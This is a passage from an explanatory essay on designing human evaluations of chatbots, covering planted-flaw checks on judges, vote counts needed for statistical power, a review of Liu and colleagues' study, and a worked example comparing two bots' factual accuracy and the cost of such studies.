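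It is better to pair the original and the flawed copy separately with the same conversation from a third bot, and to assign judges to the two pairs at random. Judges who saw the original and the copy side by side would spot the difference immediately, which would not show whether they notice such errors in normal conditions. The drop in win rate from the original to the copy measures how much the flaw affects votes. After voting, judges should also say whether either bot made a false statement or failed to answer a question, and point to the reply. Comparing these answers with the votes shows whether judges missed the flaw or noticed it and voted for that bot anyway.

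| Win rate of the flawed copy | Do judges point to the flaw? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Yes | Judges notice the flaw and count it against the bot |
| Unchanged | Yes | Judges notice it when asked, but don't mind |
| Unchanged | No | Judges miss it |
| Rises | No | The flawed reply is more appealing |

In the second case, better-informed judges won't help, so researchers need a separate score for accuracy. In the third case, it might help to give judges sources or more time, or to use expert judges.

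Both versions of the reply should be about equally long, since voters tend to prefer longer replies. The flaw should be in an exchange that nobody mentions again, so that the rest of the conversation still makes sense. Researchers should vary its position, because people may give more weight to the end of a chat. They should also include some copies with harmless rewording instead of a flaw, which should leave the win rate unchanged.

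Detecting a drop in win rate from 50% to 40% with 80% power takes about 390 votes for each version. With far fewer votes, an unchanged win rate would be weak evidence that no such drop had occurred.

Existing quality checks, such as Ji and colleagues' broken bot, use much cruder flaws. Subasic and colleagues mixed random replies and reworded human replies in with the language models' replies. People rated the random replies lowest and the reworded human ones highest. These checks show that people are paying attention, but a judge can recognise a random reply without being able to spot a wrong number. Wu and Aji's edited answers came closer to a planted-flaw check, but they were single answers rather than conversations.

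### How many votes to collect

Researchers who keep collecting votes until one bot is significantly ahead will find false differences too often, because each check of the results is another chance for a random lead to look significant. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) instead calculated the number of votes in advance for a study of four chatbots based on the language model GPT-2. At each turn, crowdworkers saw replies from two bots. Some had to choose the better reply, while others selected every reply they found appropriate, which could be both or neither.

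Liu and colleagues planned for either 196 forced choices or 667 turns of the other kind, aiming for 80% power to detect a 10-point difference in win rates. But the two sample sizes correspond to different gaps. With 196 forced choices, researchers can detect a 60–40 split, which is a 20-point gap. Detecting a 55–45 split would take about 780 forced choices.

The two methods generally agreed on which bot was better. The table shows how often people selected the baseline bot's replies and each rival's. The last column is for people who, if they liked neither reply, continued with a random one.

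| Rival of the baseline bot | Forced choice | Any appropriate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, trained on conversations about assigned topics | 62% to 38% | 58% to 48% |
| Same size, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 62% to 38% | 57% to 51% |
| Smaller, same training | 61% to 39% | 57% to 45% |

The middle row shows how forced choices can make two similar bots look more different. The baseline bot's lead was significant when people had to choose one reply, but not when they could select both, which they did in 14% of turns.

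Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison in the top row three times with each method, and the difference was significant every time. When people judged one bot at a time, they approved between 83% and 94% of replies, and the smallest bot ranked first. The researchers suspect that some workers approved every reply. Researchers who ask a yes-or-no question therefore need to plant some bad replies to identify such workers.

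Reply order also affected people's choices. They selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%. Liu and colleagues randomized the order, so the effect didn't favour any bot.

A weakness of the study is that it counted every turn as an independent vote, although the 199 forced choices in the top row came from only 20 conversations. Liu and colleagues found no sign that being chosen in one turn helped a bot in the next, but a partner's taste or topic could still influence all the choices in a conversation. If each conversation provides *m* votes with a correlation of ρ between them, researchers need about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many votes as they would if the votes were independent. With ten votes per conversation and a correlation of just 0.1, they need 1.9 times as many. Twenty conversations are also too few for studying rare errors, because they cover at most 20 partners' interests.

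### A worked example

Suppose a company has two equally likeable bots. Bot A gets 5% of specific factual questions wrong and Bot B gets 15% wrong, but the company doesn't know this. It wants to find out which bot is more accurate and whether customers would notice the difference.

The company recruits partners who each know a subject well, such as beekeeping, tax returns or Italian comics. Before chatting, each partner writes four questions, with an answer and a source for each. The partner then has an 18-turn chat with each bot, in random order and without knowing which is which. In each chat, the partner asks the four questions and one follow-up to each. A beekeeper might ask how long a queen takes to develop, then what date she will emerge if the egg was laid on 1 May. A bot that has only memorised the first answer may get the second wrong.

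If we ignore the follow-ups, about 48% of Bot B's chats will contain at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.85⁴), compared with 19% of Bot A's (1 − 0.95⁴). A judge then reads one partner's two chats side by side. Only Bot B makes an error in 39% of pairs, and only Bot A does in 10%. We assume the votes split evenly in the other pairs.

The result also depends on the judges. The table uses the rates at which Wu and Aji's judges penalized major errors, 59% for crowdworkers and 83% for experts. Its first row is a baseline that assumes short open chats in which each bot gets a single factual question in one chat out of ten.

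| Chats and judges | Bot A's win rate | Votes needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Short open chats, expert judges | 50.3% | about 180,000 |
| Planned questions, crowdworkers | 52.6% | about 2,800 |
| Planned questions, expert judges | 59.7% | about 210 |

The figures in the lower two rows are probably optimistic, because one error in a long chat is harder to notice than several major errors in a short answer. A planted-flaw check with the company's own judges would give better figures.

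Checking the answers directly takes much less data than voting. If the answers are independent, about 140 from each bot are enough to detect the difference between error rates of 5% and 15%. Answers in the same chat won't be quite independent, because a bot that is weak on beekeeping may get several of the beekeeper's questions wrong. With four answers per chat and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the company would need 1.6 times as many answers, so it might check 240 from 60 chats per bot.

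The company now has three results for each bot: its win rate, its accuracy and the share of questions it answered. If the checks show that Bot B makes three times as many errors but judges still split evenly, customers would probably not notice the difference either, at least in a single chat. This is a reason to rely on the accuracy score when choosing a bot. The errors could still do harm, because a beekeeper who relies on the wrong date may open the hive too early or too late.

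### Costs and objections

Ji and colleagues spent no more than $25 per bot, but only because they paid workers very little. Workers received $0.99 for six conversations of nearly seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or about £2.25 per comparison.

Paying the partners in the worked example £9 an hour for 420 seven-minute chats would cost about £440. If the 210 votes took ten minutes each, judging would take another 35 hours. Checking 480 answers at *KnowMT-Bench*'s pace would take 80 to 160 hours, probably at a higher hourly rate, though the partners' notes should speed it up. A planted-flaw check with two versions needs about 780 votes, or 130 hours at ten minutes each. A research group could spread that cost over several studies by using the same judges.

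Experts are hard to recruit even with funding. Clinicians could sign in to MedArena through a professional network that includes over 80% of American doctors, but in about eight months, 357 users cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. That average of 24 votes per pair of models is enough to distinguish only the most unequal pairs. Only about 20% of the conversations went beyond the first question and answer. Researchers can make better use of experts by having them write questions and check answers, which takes far fewer people than collecting votes.

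Probing chats show how often a bot fails when someone asks a hard question, and researchers can use ordinary chats to find out how often people ask one. If a customer asked two such questions a day, Bot B would give one more false answer than Bot A about every five days. Probing is unlike ordinary use, since friends don't quiz each other on four facts and challenge every answer, and a bot that does badly under questioning may be fine company. But people do ask assistants for information. Petrova and colleagues classified 71.5% of their conversations as information seeking, although participants could talk about anything.

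Researchers can collect different kinds of chat and report the results for each kind separately. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on the Google chatbot of that name, describes asking one group of crowdworkers to talk naturally, another to raise a sensitive topic, and a third to try to provoke unsafe replies. An average over such groups would depend on how many chats of each kind the researchers collected, so it would be a poor measure of what users experience.

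Long chats also tire the people who hold or read them. Yang and colleagues asked people to have at least 20 exchanges with each of seven bots before rating them, which took each person about 90 minutes. Judges who only read can share the work by assessing one pair of chats each. ACUTE-Eval greys out the partner's side of the chat, but researchers can instead highlight the partner's main questions, so that judges quickly find the important exchanges and see when a bot hasn't answered. Highlighting also makes judges pay more attention to those questions than ordinary readers would. It therefore suits a test of whether the bot answers, but preference votes should come from other judges who see the chats without highlighting.
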